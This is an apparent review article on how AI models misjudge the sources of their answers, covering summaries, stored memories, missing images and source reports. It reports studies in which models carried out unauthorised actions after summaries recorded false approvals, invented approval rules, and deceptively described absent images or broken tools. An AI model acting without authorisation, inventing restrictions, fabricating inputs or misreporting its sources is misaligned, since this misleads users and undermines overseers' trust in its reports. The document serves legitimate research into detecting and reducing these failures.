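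In *The Price of Meaning*, Qwen2.5 almost always found a fact among fewer than 100 similar ones, but almost never among 200 or more. This sudden drop may be partly due to the experiment's set-up, since one of Roig's models still answered 82 per cent of single-document questions correctly at 200,000 tokens.

### Summaries that replace the text

Even when the input is long, all of its text remains available to the model. The model's situation becomes even more like human memory when software replaces the text with a summary. This often happens with agents, which are models that use tools to work through long tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual method, called compaction. When the history fills most of the input space, usually 90 to 95 per cent, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026)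 notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

After compaction, a model has to judge earlier events from what is left, often the gist, much as a person does. In an example from *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a user asks for type hints, a kind of label in computer code, to be used "everywhere", but the summary records only that the user prefers a consistent style with type hints. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a summary that records a cancer drug's effect against several related enzymes but omits the measurements that distinguish its effect on each.

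According to *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), systems that summarise conversations for storage also tend to drop hedges, attributions and dates. The paper cites earlier research in which 55 per cent of stored statements based on conversational hearsay no longer showed how well founded the claim was, compared with 7 per cent of those based on business email. People use such details to work out where a memory came from, and a model that has only the summary cannot recover them.

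Summaries can also contain things that never happened. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had small open models carry out invented office and coding tasks, with a fixed record of which actions were permitted. In one task, a man named Ben Mehta approved a change of name and then withdrew his approval. The model's summary described his approval as conditional. In two of four runs, the model that continued from this summary made the change. It never did when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral filler.

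Errors like this were rare. On new tasks, false approvals appeared in 0.1 per cent of one model's summaries and invented restrictions in 1.2 per cent. For another model, the figures were 1.3 and 2.4 per cent. Chu's method probably missed some errors. Removing the false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, in an analysis that Chu had not planned. In a later set of 48 runs, unauthorised actions fell from 17 to 11.

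Most of the invented restrictions in Chu's first set of tasks seem to have begun in the model's own reasoning. The reasoning included a guess that an ordinary action needed approval, and the summary then presented the guess as a requirement. A student makes a similar error by thinking of "sleep" while listening to a tape and later believing that the word was on it. Chu's instructions had included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence specifying where requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 5.0 to 1.8 per cent, and on new tasks from 1.8 to 0.3 per cent.

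When a model repeats an invented rule from a summary, its report is grounded in its current input but wrong about the history that the summary replaced. If a user asks whether the rule was "in the input" without specifying which text they mean, the model could therefore give a correct answer that misleads them.

The information kept in a summary can also affect how sure a model sounds. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), the same model either declined to answer or confidently gave a wrong value, depending only on what its compressed memory had kept.

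### Stored memories

Some systems keep short notes about a user and add the relevant ones to the model's input in later conversations. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested several such systems on long, invented conversations between users and an assistant. The assistant sometimes mentioned a false but plausible detail about the user, who neither confirmed nor denied it. A good system would store what users said about themselves and ignore these unconfirmed details.

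The table shows results for the shorter of two sets of conversations. The ratio of the two storage rates is a likelihood ratio for whether a detail is in memory.

| System | True details stored (%) | Unconfirmed details stored (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74 | 55 | 1.3 |
| Mem0 | 43 | 43 | 1.0 |
| Supermemory | 42 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Memobase | 15 | 19 | 0.8 |

These ratios are close to those for critical lures in 1995. A detail's presence in memory was almost no evidence that it was true rather than made up by the assistant. The ratios are approximate because Chen and colleagues may not have scored the two kinds of detail equally strictly. When GPT-4o answered questions using the stored notes, between 15 and 30 per cent of its answers contained invented or incorrect information, depending on the system and conversation length.

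The test deliberately included misleading details, and ordinary use seems to produce fewer errors. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) compared ChatGPT's stored memories of real users with what those users had written. A model classified 77 per cent of the memories as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that the classifying model was not given.

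Checking memories against earlier conversations can help, but *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that models accepted more unsupported memories when the history contained plausible, related statements than when it contained irrelevant ones. More detailed checks led some models to reject more valid memories. When Gemma had to verify four additional true statements, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3 to 2.6 per cent, while Qwen's share barely changed.

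### Where familiarity comes from

The second gap in the analogy is where the familiarity comes from. A critical lure becomes familiar mainly through the list, whereas a model learned that Nintendo has its headquarters in Kyoto long before a user gave it a report on the company.

The difference between relying on the input and relying on familiarity is one of degree, because an input can also make a claim seem familiar. The smaller Gemma model accepted critical lures but no other unlisted words. Both kinds of word were presumably in its training data, so the lists must have led it to accept the lures. Training also cannot explain why GPT-4.1 accepted recombined pairs of nonsense names.

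Roediger and McDermott separated the effect of hearing a list from the effect of prior knowledge by including lures from lists that the students had not heard. An equivalent test would ask a model whether the claim about Kyoto appears in a document on gardening, and then whether it appears in a report on Nintendo that omits the claim. If the model accepts the claim more often with the Nintendo report, the report has added to the effect of the model's trained knowledge.

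A false claim can also get nearly all its familiarity from the document. Suppose the report shows that sales fell in Japan and rose in Europe. The claim that sales rose in Japan combines familiar parts, as Cao and colleagues' pairs do, but a model can reject it by finding the sentence that contradicts it. No sentence in the report contradicts the claim about Kyoto, so the model has to detect that the report contains no support for it.

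## Reports about inputs that were never supplied

Suppose a user asks a model to summarise a company report on Nintendo but forgets to attach it, and the model answers that the report shows a fall in sales. Because the model never received the report, we know without checking it that everything the answer attributes to it is plausibility-driven, even if sales really did fall. A student who falsely remembers "sleep" has at least heard 15 related words, whereas this model has only the question and its training.

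### Confident descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without supplying any images. The questions covered 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. They counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 per cent of the time on average. All of the models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them.

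The mirages were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that identified it. People use such details to judge where a memory came from, but asking the models for them would not have exposed the mirages, because the models invented the details too.

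Instructions to rely on the evidence made the problem worse. When Asadi and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction, common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Wang and Song's warning about accuracy backfired in a similar way.

Models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs. The difference disappeared when the message included the line "Number of attachments: 1". This line falsely indicates that an image is attached, so if a model then describes one, its input has misled it as well as its training.

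Asadi and colleagues used the same line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images. They asked about five kinds of image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but more responses named a disease than gave either of these. Heart attacks and skin cancer, which need urgent attention, came up often. If a patient's photograph of a mole failed to upload, a model that behaved this way might report a melanoma.

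A mirage rate is a kind of false-alarm rate, so it limits how much a description can prove. Even if a model describes every image it receives, a mirage rate of 60 per cent gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60). At 95 per cent, the ratio is 1.05, so a confident description is almost no evidence that the model received an image.

### Correct answers without images

Models answer many questions about images correctly without being given the images. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions about images and videos, with and without the visual material. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without it.

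Lucky guesses account for some of this. One of the six sets consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 80 per cent on such questions with the images, tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent, which is 62.5 per cent of the model's accuracy.

The share also varied between models. The table shows accuracy with images, accuracy without them, and the share kept, calculated from the numbers of correct answers that Asadi and colleagues report for three of the sets, all multiple-choice.

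| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University subjects | 76 → 48 (63%) | 68 → 50 (73%) | 81 → 45 (55%) |
| Medicine | 66 → 44 (67%) | 66 → 49 (75%) | 78 → 38 (49%) |
| Microscopy | 62 → 44 (71%) | 64 → 45 (71%) | 69 → 32 (47%) |

Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate with images and the least accurate without them, so the images raised its accuracy the most.

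Models can also find answers in the wording of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it beat every large model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It had evidently learnt patterns in the questions that pointed to the answers.

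These results do not show that models ignore images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim this. A model that can answer without an X-ray may still base its answer on the X-ray when it has one. Abbas and colleagues found a similar pattern with edited documents.

### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also compared two prompts for questions without images. In the first, they asked the question as if the image were there. In the second, they added that "the image has been removed for this question" and told the model to make its best guess and give its reasons. They tested only GPT-5.1, on the three sets of questions in the table.

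GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three sets when told that the image was missing. Of the 30 university subjects, the first prompt produced better results in 23, the second in five, and they tied in two. If the prompts were equally good, a split this uneven would happen about once in a thousand times.

The evidence was the same in both cases, so the wording must have changed how the model answered, much as changes in instructions affect people's remember responses. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model has two modes, and that when it hasn't been told the image is missing, it behaves as though it had one and can use patterns that it doesn't use when it has been told.

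The experiment can't establish this because the second prompt changed several things at once, any of which might have reduced accuracy. It mentioned the missing image, invited a guess, asked for reasons and contradicted an earlier instruction to answer from the image. A better comparison would ask for reasons in both prompts and include a third prompt that mentions the missing image without inviting a guess.

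The drop also doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 could detect the missing image under the first prompt. That prompt required it to choose one of the options, and a correct choice looks the same whether or not the model had detected that the image was missing.

People who write such questions often use a prompt like the second one to find and remove those that a model can answer without the image. If models do better when nobody mentions the missing image, this check will miss some of those questions.

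### The laboratories' own tests

OpenAI has measured the same behaviour as a form of deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from questions about charts. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered deceptively 87 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking did so 9 per cent of the time. When a web-browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61 and 11 per cent.

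OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on similar tasks. It removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do what the user asked. The improvement was much smaller on a broader test of questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. There, o3 recognised 44 per cent of the cases in which it should not answer, and GPT-5 Thinking 53 per cent. The training therefore seems to have helped mainly in the situations it covered.

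The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, reports how often two newer models tried to answer questions about missing charts.

| Instructions about the form of the answer | GPT-5.1 Thinking (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Lenient | 34.1 | 54.0 |

The 9 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI described the measure differently in the earlier card. The rate clearly rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, however. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to the strict instructions, which GPT-5.2 followed more often. A model told to output only an integer cannot comply and also mention that the chart is missing. This does not explain why the rate also rose under lenient instructions.

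Asking GPT-5.2 for an integer probably changed how it responded to a missing chart, rather than how well it detected that the chart was missing. The same test can therefore give very different results without any difference in what a model can detect.

The test is also weak evidence of how often such errors happen in ordinary use, where most users presumably attach the image they ask about. In real ChatGPT traffic, the overall deception rate fell from 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, while the missing-chart rate on the test rose.

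OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates rates of deception from a representative sample of conversations. It also reports that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health. This made GPT-5.4's answers more precise when it had enough information, but it was worse at seeking information that might be missing.

More recent models do better when a tool is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both were set to reason for as long as possible. This ratio does not show how often either model failed.

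*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for "input hallucinations", in which Claude misrepresents its own context, for instance by inventing the content of a missing input. One set of 500 prompts asks for work that requires tools Claude does not have, such as running code or reading files. Another 500 prompts refer to something that was not included, such as an attachment. Of the laboratories' tests, this second set is the closest to the forgotten report on Nintendo.

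Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than the company's previous models. The finding comes from an automated audit of many kinds of behaviour. Like OpenAI's figure for Astra, it shows that models are improving but not how often they still make the error.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation of why models answer questions about missing images. A model learns from images paired with questions and answers, and training reduces its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best one that uses it, and the difference is:

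extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the image always settles a yes-or-no question, a model that ignores it loses 1 bit of information per question when half the answers are "yes", 0.47 bits when 90 per cent are, and only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains by using the image.

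The training data also contain no questions with missing or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a model for answering them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. Medical images are often collected because they show something noteworthy, which would explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many diseases.

They tested whether adding the missing cases to training would help. They first trained part of each model to match images with questions. They then showed each training question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. For the last three, the correct response was to decline.

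They used this method to train ten open models, some of them several times, which gave 15 trained versions. The original models gave mirages for 45 to 88 per cent of the blank and wrong images, and the trained versions for 3 to 18 per cent. Another model judged the responses. Comparison with human labels showed that it called too many of them mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

The table gives averages for four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The likelihood ratio compares how often the model answered when it had the proper image with how often it gave a mirage. The ratio is approximate because every response to a proper image counts as an answer unless the judge called it a refusal.

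| Image supplied | Mirages before training (%) | Mirages after training (%) | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | About 200 |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 24 |
| Wrong, from the same field | 37.5 | 24.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Training made an answer excellent evidence that the image was not blank, but the answer did much less to rule out a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray. "Remember" responses in the 1995 experiments had a similar weakness.

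The training also raised refusals to answer questions about proper images from 2.6 to 14.8 per cent. In one version of another model, InternVL3, mirages fell to 2.9 per cent, but the model refused 44 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

### What the trained models learnt

Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL on different sets of training examples to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the percentage of mirages for each kind of image, and the percentage of proper images for which the model wrongly declined.

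| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same field | Wrong, other field | Proper image declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72 | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| Proper images only | 100 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Proper and blank images | 0 | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Proper images, some with unanswerable questions | 91 | 72 | 69 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds of image | 0 | 17 | 1 | 22 |

Training on proper images alone made mirages almost universal, which fits the idea that ordinary training never discourages them. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages for blank images but barely affected other mirages. That model had learnt to decline when the image was black, rather than whenever the image didn't support an answer. Training a model to refuse unanswerable questions about proper images also did little to prevent mirages for blank or wrong images.

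The model trained on all four kinds learnt something more general. It answered about 78 per cent of questions when given the right image, but gave mirages for only 17 per cent of wrong images from the same field. Recognising the type of image would not have been enough, because a chest X-ray was right for one question and wrong for another. The model must have compared the image with the question to some extent.

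The skill also carried over to new material. Ahmed and colleagues trained the model on nine of their ten fields and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each field. On average, it gave mirages for 9.0 per cent of blank and wrong images, compared with 8.5 per cent for the model trained on every field. On MMStar, a separate set of questions, the full method reduced mirages from 38 to 5 per cent and left accuracy almost unchanged.

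Training also made the model less sensitive to wording. An instruction to answer directly raised the original model's mirage rate from 45 to 90 per cent, much as strict output rules seem to have affected GPT-5.2. The trained model's rate rose only from 14 to 16 per cent. Its refusals therefore depended more on the image and less on the form of the request, which makes them better evidence about the input.

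### Checking the image against the question

A separate program can check whether an image suits a question without changing the model that answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) does this with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The program divides the image into patches and measures how closely the best-matching patches resemble the question at each stage of CLIP's processing. In a suitable image, some patches should match the question increasingly well in the later stages. If the overall score is too low, the system declines to answer.

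The study tested 14 models on about 19,000 combinations of images and questions. A quarter had the correct image, and the rest had a blank or wrong one. Without the check, the models gave mirages in 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of all cases. The highest possible rate was 75 per cent, so the models at the top of that range were answering regardless of the image.

The check reduced the rate to 7.5 per cent of all cases, or 10 per cent of those with a blank or wrong image. It sorted 83.5 per cent of the images correctly into related, unrelated and blank. Adding other signals, including the answering model's own judgement of the image, lowered the rate to between 5.9 and 7.2 per cent. With the full system, answers took about 6 per cent longer.

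This protects a user but doesn't show what the answering model can detect, because CLIP does most of the detecting. CLIP also measures similarity of meaning, the same kind of measure by which "sleep" passed as a listed word, so images from the same field are again the hardest to reject.

Ahmed and colleagues compared their training to a similar check with another image-and-text model. The two were about equally good at stopping mirages. Training can also change answers, which a check can only block, and the trained model gave more correct answers about proper images, 45 per cent against 38.

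### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach is to look for signs of a mirage inside the model. A probe is a small program that learns to predict something from the numbers a model computes while processing text and images. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise answers that seemed not to depend on an image the model had been given.

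They couldn't observe this dependence directly, so they compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. If the two agreed and used similar words, they labelled the first answer mirage-like. If the model said it could not answer when the image was missing, they labelled the first answer genuine. They then rephrased questions until they had one answer of each kind for the same image, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

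Guessing would be right half the time on these pairs. Simple probes identified 72 per cent of answers correctly in a model with 2 billion parameters and 61 per cent in one with 32 billion. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92 and 77 per cent, but those results are less useful in practice because a user normally has only one answer, with no match to compare it to.

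The labels may also be wrong. A model that examines an X-ray and finds what it expected may give the same answer it would have given without the X-ray. That answer would be labelled mirage-like even though it was grounded. The probes therefore predict how a model behaves when the image is missing, which may not show whether it used the image when it had one.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a different probe, which used the internal activity of the original Qwen2.5-VL to detect whether the image suited the question. It cut the mirage rate to 5.4 per cent but rejected 38 per cent of proper images. Their trained model had a mirage rate of 6.0 per cent and declined 29 per cent of proper images. The original model's internal activity contained much of the information needed to decline, but the model answered anyway. Training may mainly have taught it to use that information.

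### Asking before answering

If a model has this information, a direct question may bring it out. Miah and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank in addition to answering the question. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model (72 billion parameters) classified 88.7 per cent of the images correctly. Even if all its errors were mirages, its mirage rate would be 11.3 per cent, compared with at least 57.3 per cent for every model under the ordinary prompt. Without the instruction to classify, it often answered as if a blank or unrelated image were suitable, even though it could usually identify such images.

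Weaker models called most images related whether they were or not. But when Ahmed and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL first decide whether the image supported the question, it made the opposite error and rejected 71 per cent of the proper images. It gave mirages for only 0.8 per cent of blank and wrong ones, so the images it accepted were very likely to be suitable, with a likelihood ratio of about 36 (0.286 ÷ 0.008). Different wording can apparently make small models either too willing or too reluctant to accept an image, so a low mirage rate means little without the rate of mistaken refusals.

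These results are encouraging for using remember-know questions with models, because a capable model's answer to a direct question about its input can be more reliable than its ordinary behaviour suggests. However, the prompts were about whether the input was suitable, which a model can check by looking at the image again. They did not test whether a particular answer had come from the image. A model could correctly classify an X-ray as related and still base its diagnosis on the question's wording.

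## What a model's statement about its source depends on

A source report is a model's own statement of where an answer came from. Such a report can be correct for the wrong reason. A model might credit a document because it looked through it again and found the answer there, which would show that the document supports the answer but not that the model used it. To find out what source reports depend on, Afendulev and colleagues let a model answer a question, altered its internal state, and then asked where the answer had come from.

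A model asked about the source of its answer may be doing one of three things. It may re-read the document and check whether the answer is there. It may judge the answer against its trained knowledge. For the capital of France, it would then claim "Paris" as its own answer but attribute "Tokyo" to the document. Or it may read a trace, which is information about the source that remains in its internal state from when it produced the answer.

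### The key-value cache

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The key works like the label on a folder, and the value like the folder's contents. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, then mixes the earlier values in those proportions. Software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

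The numbers a model stores in its cache for a token depend on all the text before it. If a model answers "Paris" after reading that the capital of France is Paris, the cache holds different numbers for that answer than it would if the document had been about melting snow. The cache can therefore contain information about the source that the words of the answer do not. The cache also allowed Afendulev and colleagues to change part of a model's state without changing a word of the question or answer.

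### Four kinds of document

The experiments began with 155 facts about capitals, continents, official languages, chemical symbols, authors, painters, composers and inventors. Each fact came with seven one-sentence documents of four kinds. The table shows an example of each kind for the question "What is the capital of France?", with the answer and source report that Afendulev and colleagues expected.

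| Kind of document | Content | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | Names Paris as France's capital | Paris | "context" |
| Counterfactual | Names Tokyo as France's capital | Tokyo | "context" |
| Irrelevant fact | Names Ottawa as Canada's capital | Paris | "knowledge" |
| Neutral sentence | Describes melting snow | Paris | "knowledge" |

The researchers tested four open models, OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. They instructed each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted its stored knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. After each answer, the model had to name its source as "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (its own). All the documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could copy cache entries from one run to another without shifting the positions of later tokens.

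They kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected source report. Between 92 and 100 per cent of runs qualified, depending on the model and document. The exception was OLMo-3-7B, for which only 81 to 82 per cent of runs with an irrelevant fact qualified, mainly because it refused to answer.

Even the unedited reports differ depending on whether the document is about France or about snow. "Paris" fits what the model knows equally well in both cases, so this counts against the idea that the model only judges its answer against what it knows.

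### Changing the document after the answer

Afendulev and colleagues tested models that had taken an answer from a document, for example by answering "Tokyo" when the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France. They then deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those for the sentence about Ottawa, leaving the entries for the question and answer unchanged. If the models identified their source by re-reading the document, they should have stopped crediting it after this edit, but all four still reported "context" in every eligible run. Likewise, when a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, inserting the sentence about Paris never led it to credit the document.

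The models quoted the replacement correctly in every eligible run, so they could read the new documents. But when the researchers asked Qwen3-32B to repeat a document they had deleted, it reconstructed the text from its own answer in 26 per cent of cases. With longer paragraphs from Wikipedia, at least 98.4 per cent of "context" reports stayed the same after the researchers deleted or replaced the document, and inserting a paragraph never produced a "context" report.

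These edits are more selective than those in ordinary use. If a user deletes a document from a conversation, the software normally has to process the later text again, which produces new cache entries. The result therefore doesn't mean that a model would keep crediting a document after a user removes it. When software replaces a long conversation with a summary, the model loses both the text and the trace.

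### Transplanting the question and answer

In the next experiment, the researchers kept the document and changed the cache entries for the question and answer. They used pairs of runs in which a model gave the same answer but reported different sources. In one pair, the model answered "Paris" both times. It reported "context" in the France run, where the document contained the fact, and "knowledge" in the snow run, where the document was about melting snow. When the researchers copied the entries for the question and answer from the France run into the snow run, the model reported "context", although the snow run's document, question and answer were unchanged. Copying the entries the other way made the model report "knowledge", although its document contained the fact.

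Every eligible report followed the transplanted entries, in both directions and on all four models. Transplants from a run with the same kind of document changed no reports. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2 to 100 per cent of reports followed the transplant.

In the snow run, the model's report changed after the transplant, although the document, the answer and the model's trained knowledge stayed the same. Something in the cache entries for the question and answer must have caused the change, because re-reading the document, judging the answer, or doing both cannot explain it.

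A transplanted trace can even override evidence still in the document. In another test, the document gave the capital as Tokyo and the model had answered "Tokyo". The researchers replaced only the entries for the question with those from the snow run. Qwen3-8B then attributed "Tokyo" to its own knowledge in 97 per cent of cases, although it could still read "Tokyo" in the document. The figure was 83 per cent for OLMo-3-7B, 68 per cent for OLMo-3.1-32B and 26 per cent for Qwen3-32B. A model's statement about where its answer came from can therefore conflict with what the same model says is in the document.

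For runs with identical answers, replacing the question's entries alone changed 75 to 100 per cent of reports on three of the four models, and replacing the answer's entries alone changed at most 3 per cent. Most of the trace therefore seems to form before the model writes anything. The trace could record either what the document contains or what the model takes from it, because the question's entries include the last position before the answer, where the model computes its first word.

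### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache that carries the trace. At each layer, they averaged the values for the question and answer in runs with a true fact, did the same for runs with an irrelevant fact, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, d, is a direction that points from "irrelevant document" towards "supporting document". They could then steer a model by adding or subtracting a multiple of it after the model had answered:

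new value = old value ± α × d

When α is 1, the change is as large as the average natural difference between the two kinds of run. The researchers calculated the directions from some types of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested them on others, such as painters and composers. They did this only on the two smaller models. The table shows the percentage of reports that changed, with OLMo-3-7B first and Qwen3-8B second.

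| Document and change | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact, direction added | 43 / 5 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neutral sentence, direction added | 13 / 0 | 89 / 2 | 100 / 100 |
| Counterfactual, direction subtracted | 0 / 13 | 61 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| True fact, direction subtracted | 0 / 0 | 47 / 97 | 98.9 / 100 |

When the document was about Ottawa and the model had answered "Paris", adding the direction made the model attribute its answer to the document. Subtracting the direction made the model attribute its answer to its own knowledge when the document gave Tokyo and it had answered "Tokyo". In both cases, the model could still repeat its answer and quote the document. Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1 per cent of reports.

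At the natural strength, however, steering changed fewer than half of the reports in every row of the table. Steering at two or three times that strength shows that the direction can control a report, but not that ordinary reports depend on it.

A further experiment used only amounts that occur naturally. Any list of numbers has a component along a given direction, just as any place on a map lies some distance east, however far north it is. Afendulev and colleagues transplanted the question and answer entries as before, but kept the recipient's own components along the fitted directions, this time for keys as well as values. Only 1.1 per cent of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's changed. When they transplanted only those components, 97.9 per cent of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's changed.

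Other directions that captured about as much of the difference between the runs had almost no such effect. These few components therefore account for nearly all of the transplant's effect on the report for pairs of runs with a true fact and an irrelevant fact.

### Support, use or both

The trace could record that the document contained an answer (support), that the model took its answer from the document (use), or both. In most of the experiments, support and use occurred together. For example, a document that named a capital for France supplied an answer and, given the instructions, determined the model's answer.

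One experiment links the trace to the model's use of the document. The researchers applied the same value directions while the model read and answered the question. The document gave the capital of France as Tokyo. When the researchers told the model to use documents, steering away from the document switched the answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris" in 71 per cent of OLMo's runs and 51 per cent of Qwen's. When they warned it that documents might be wrong and it had answered "Paris", steering towards the document switched 85 per cent of OLMo's answers and 73 per cent of Qwen's to "Tokyo". Random directions switched at most 4 per cent of answers, except when steering OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24 per cent.

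So the directions that control the report also influence which source the model uses. But they would also do this if they only represented whether the document contained an answer, because a model that treats a document as irrelevant will answer from what it already knows.

Afendulev and colleagues held support constant by keeping the Tokyo document and varying the instructions, so that the model answered "Tokyo" in some runs and "Paris" in others. From this contrast they subtracted the effect that the change of instructions had with an irrelevant document. They used the result as a new direction, which they added to or subtracted from the answer's values. At an α of 3, subtracting it removed 72 per cent of OLMo's "context" reports and all of Qwen's when the document was counterfactual. Adding it when the document was irrelevant created "context" reports in 38 per cent of OLMo's runs and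 2.5 per cent of Qwen's.

This is some evidence that the trace contains information about use. But the answers also differed between the runs, so the new direction may partly represent the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris". Only 48 per cent of OLMo's items and 78 per cent of Qwen's behaved as the comparison required. Afendulev and colleagues do not settle the question.

The experiments also did not measure how accurate source reports are, because the researchers excluded runs in which the answer or report was unexpected before the edit. "Every eligible report" therefore means every report from the remaining runs. The researchers used one wording of the source question, permitted two replies, and asked it immediately after the model's answer in conversations of fewer than 300 tokens. In Ranjan and colleagues' experiment, where other text came between the words and the questions about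 them, most models could barely identify who had supplied a word.

No experiment tested claims that were familiar to the model but missing from its context. The models answered a question about France and then named their source. Nobody asked them whether a document about Nintendo mentioned Kyoto, or what it said about the company's headquarters. If a model wrongly stated that the document mentioned Kyoto, it might have a trace marking the source as "knowledge", and a source report would then be useful for catching the error. But whatever led the model to make the claim might also have produced a trace marking the source as "context".

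### Source reports tested against behaviour

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of similar statements in *Did the Model Use That?*. They asked models trivia questions with an answer suggested by the user, and told the models to end each reply by naming the information they had relied on, or "none". They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer when it was suggested but rarely otherwise.

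Nine of eleven leading models credited only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71 per cent of influential suggestions but also 65 per cent of those that had made no difference, a likelihood ratio of 1.1. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55 per cent of influential suggestions and 23 per cent of the others, a ratio of 2.4. Zhou and colleagues summarise each model by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that always gave the same reply would score 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

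The two studies count different replies as correct. Suppose a document says that the capital of France is Paris. A model that has already learned this would answer "Paris" without the document, so Zhou and colleagues count "none" as the correct statement of its source. Afendulev and colleagues excluded such a run if the model did not credit the document. Both standards are defensible, because removing the document would probably leave the answer the same, while editing it would probably change the answer. The model cannot tell which standard applies unless the question defines "source".

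Models may also treat documents and users differently. Without extra training, Qwen3-8B almost never credited a user's suggestion. When Zhou and colleagues gave it passages that argued for a wrong answer, it credited the passages even when they had made no difference to its answer. This tendency to credit documents fits its "context" reports in Afendulev and colleagues' experiments.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own answers, correcting only the final statement about the source to match whether the suggestion had been influential. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90 across the four models. After training, Qwen3-8B credited 86 per cent of influential suggestions and 14 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 6.

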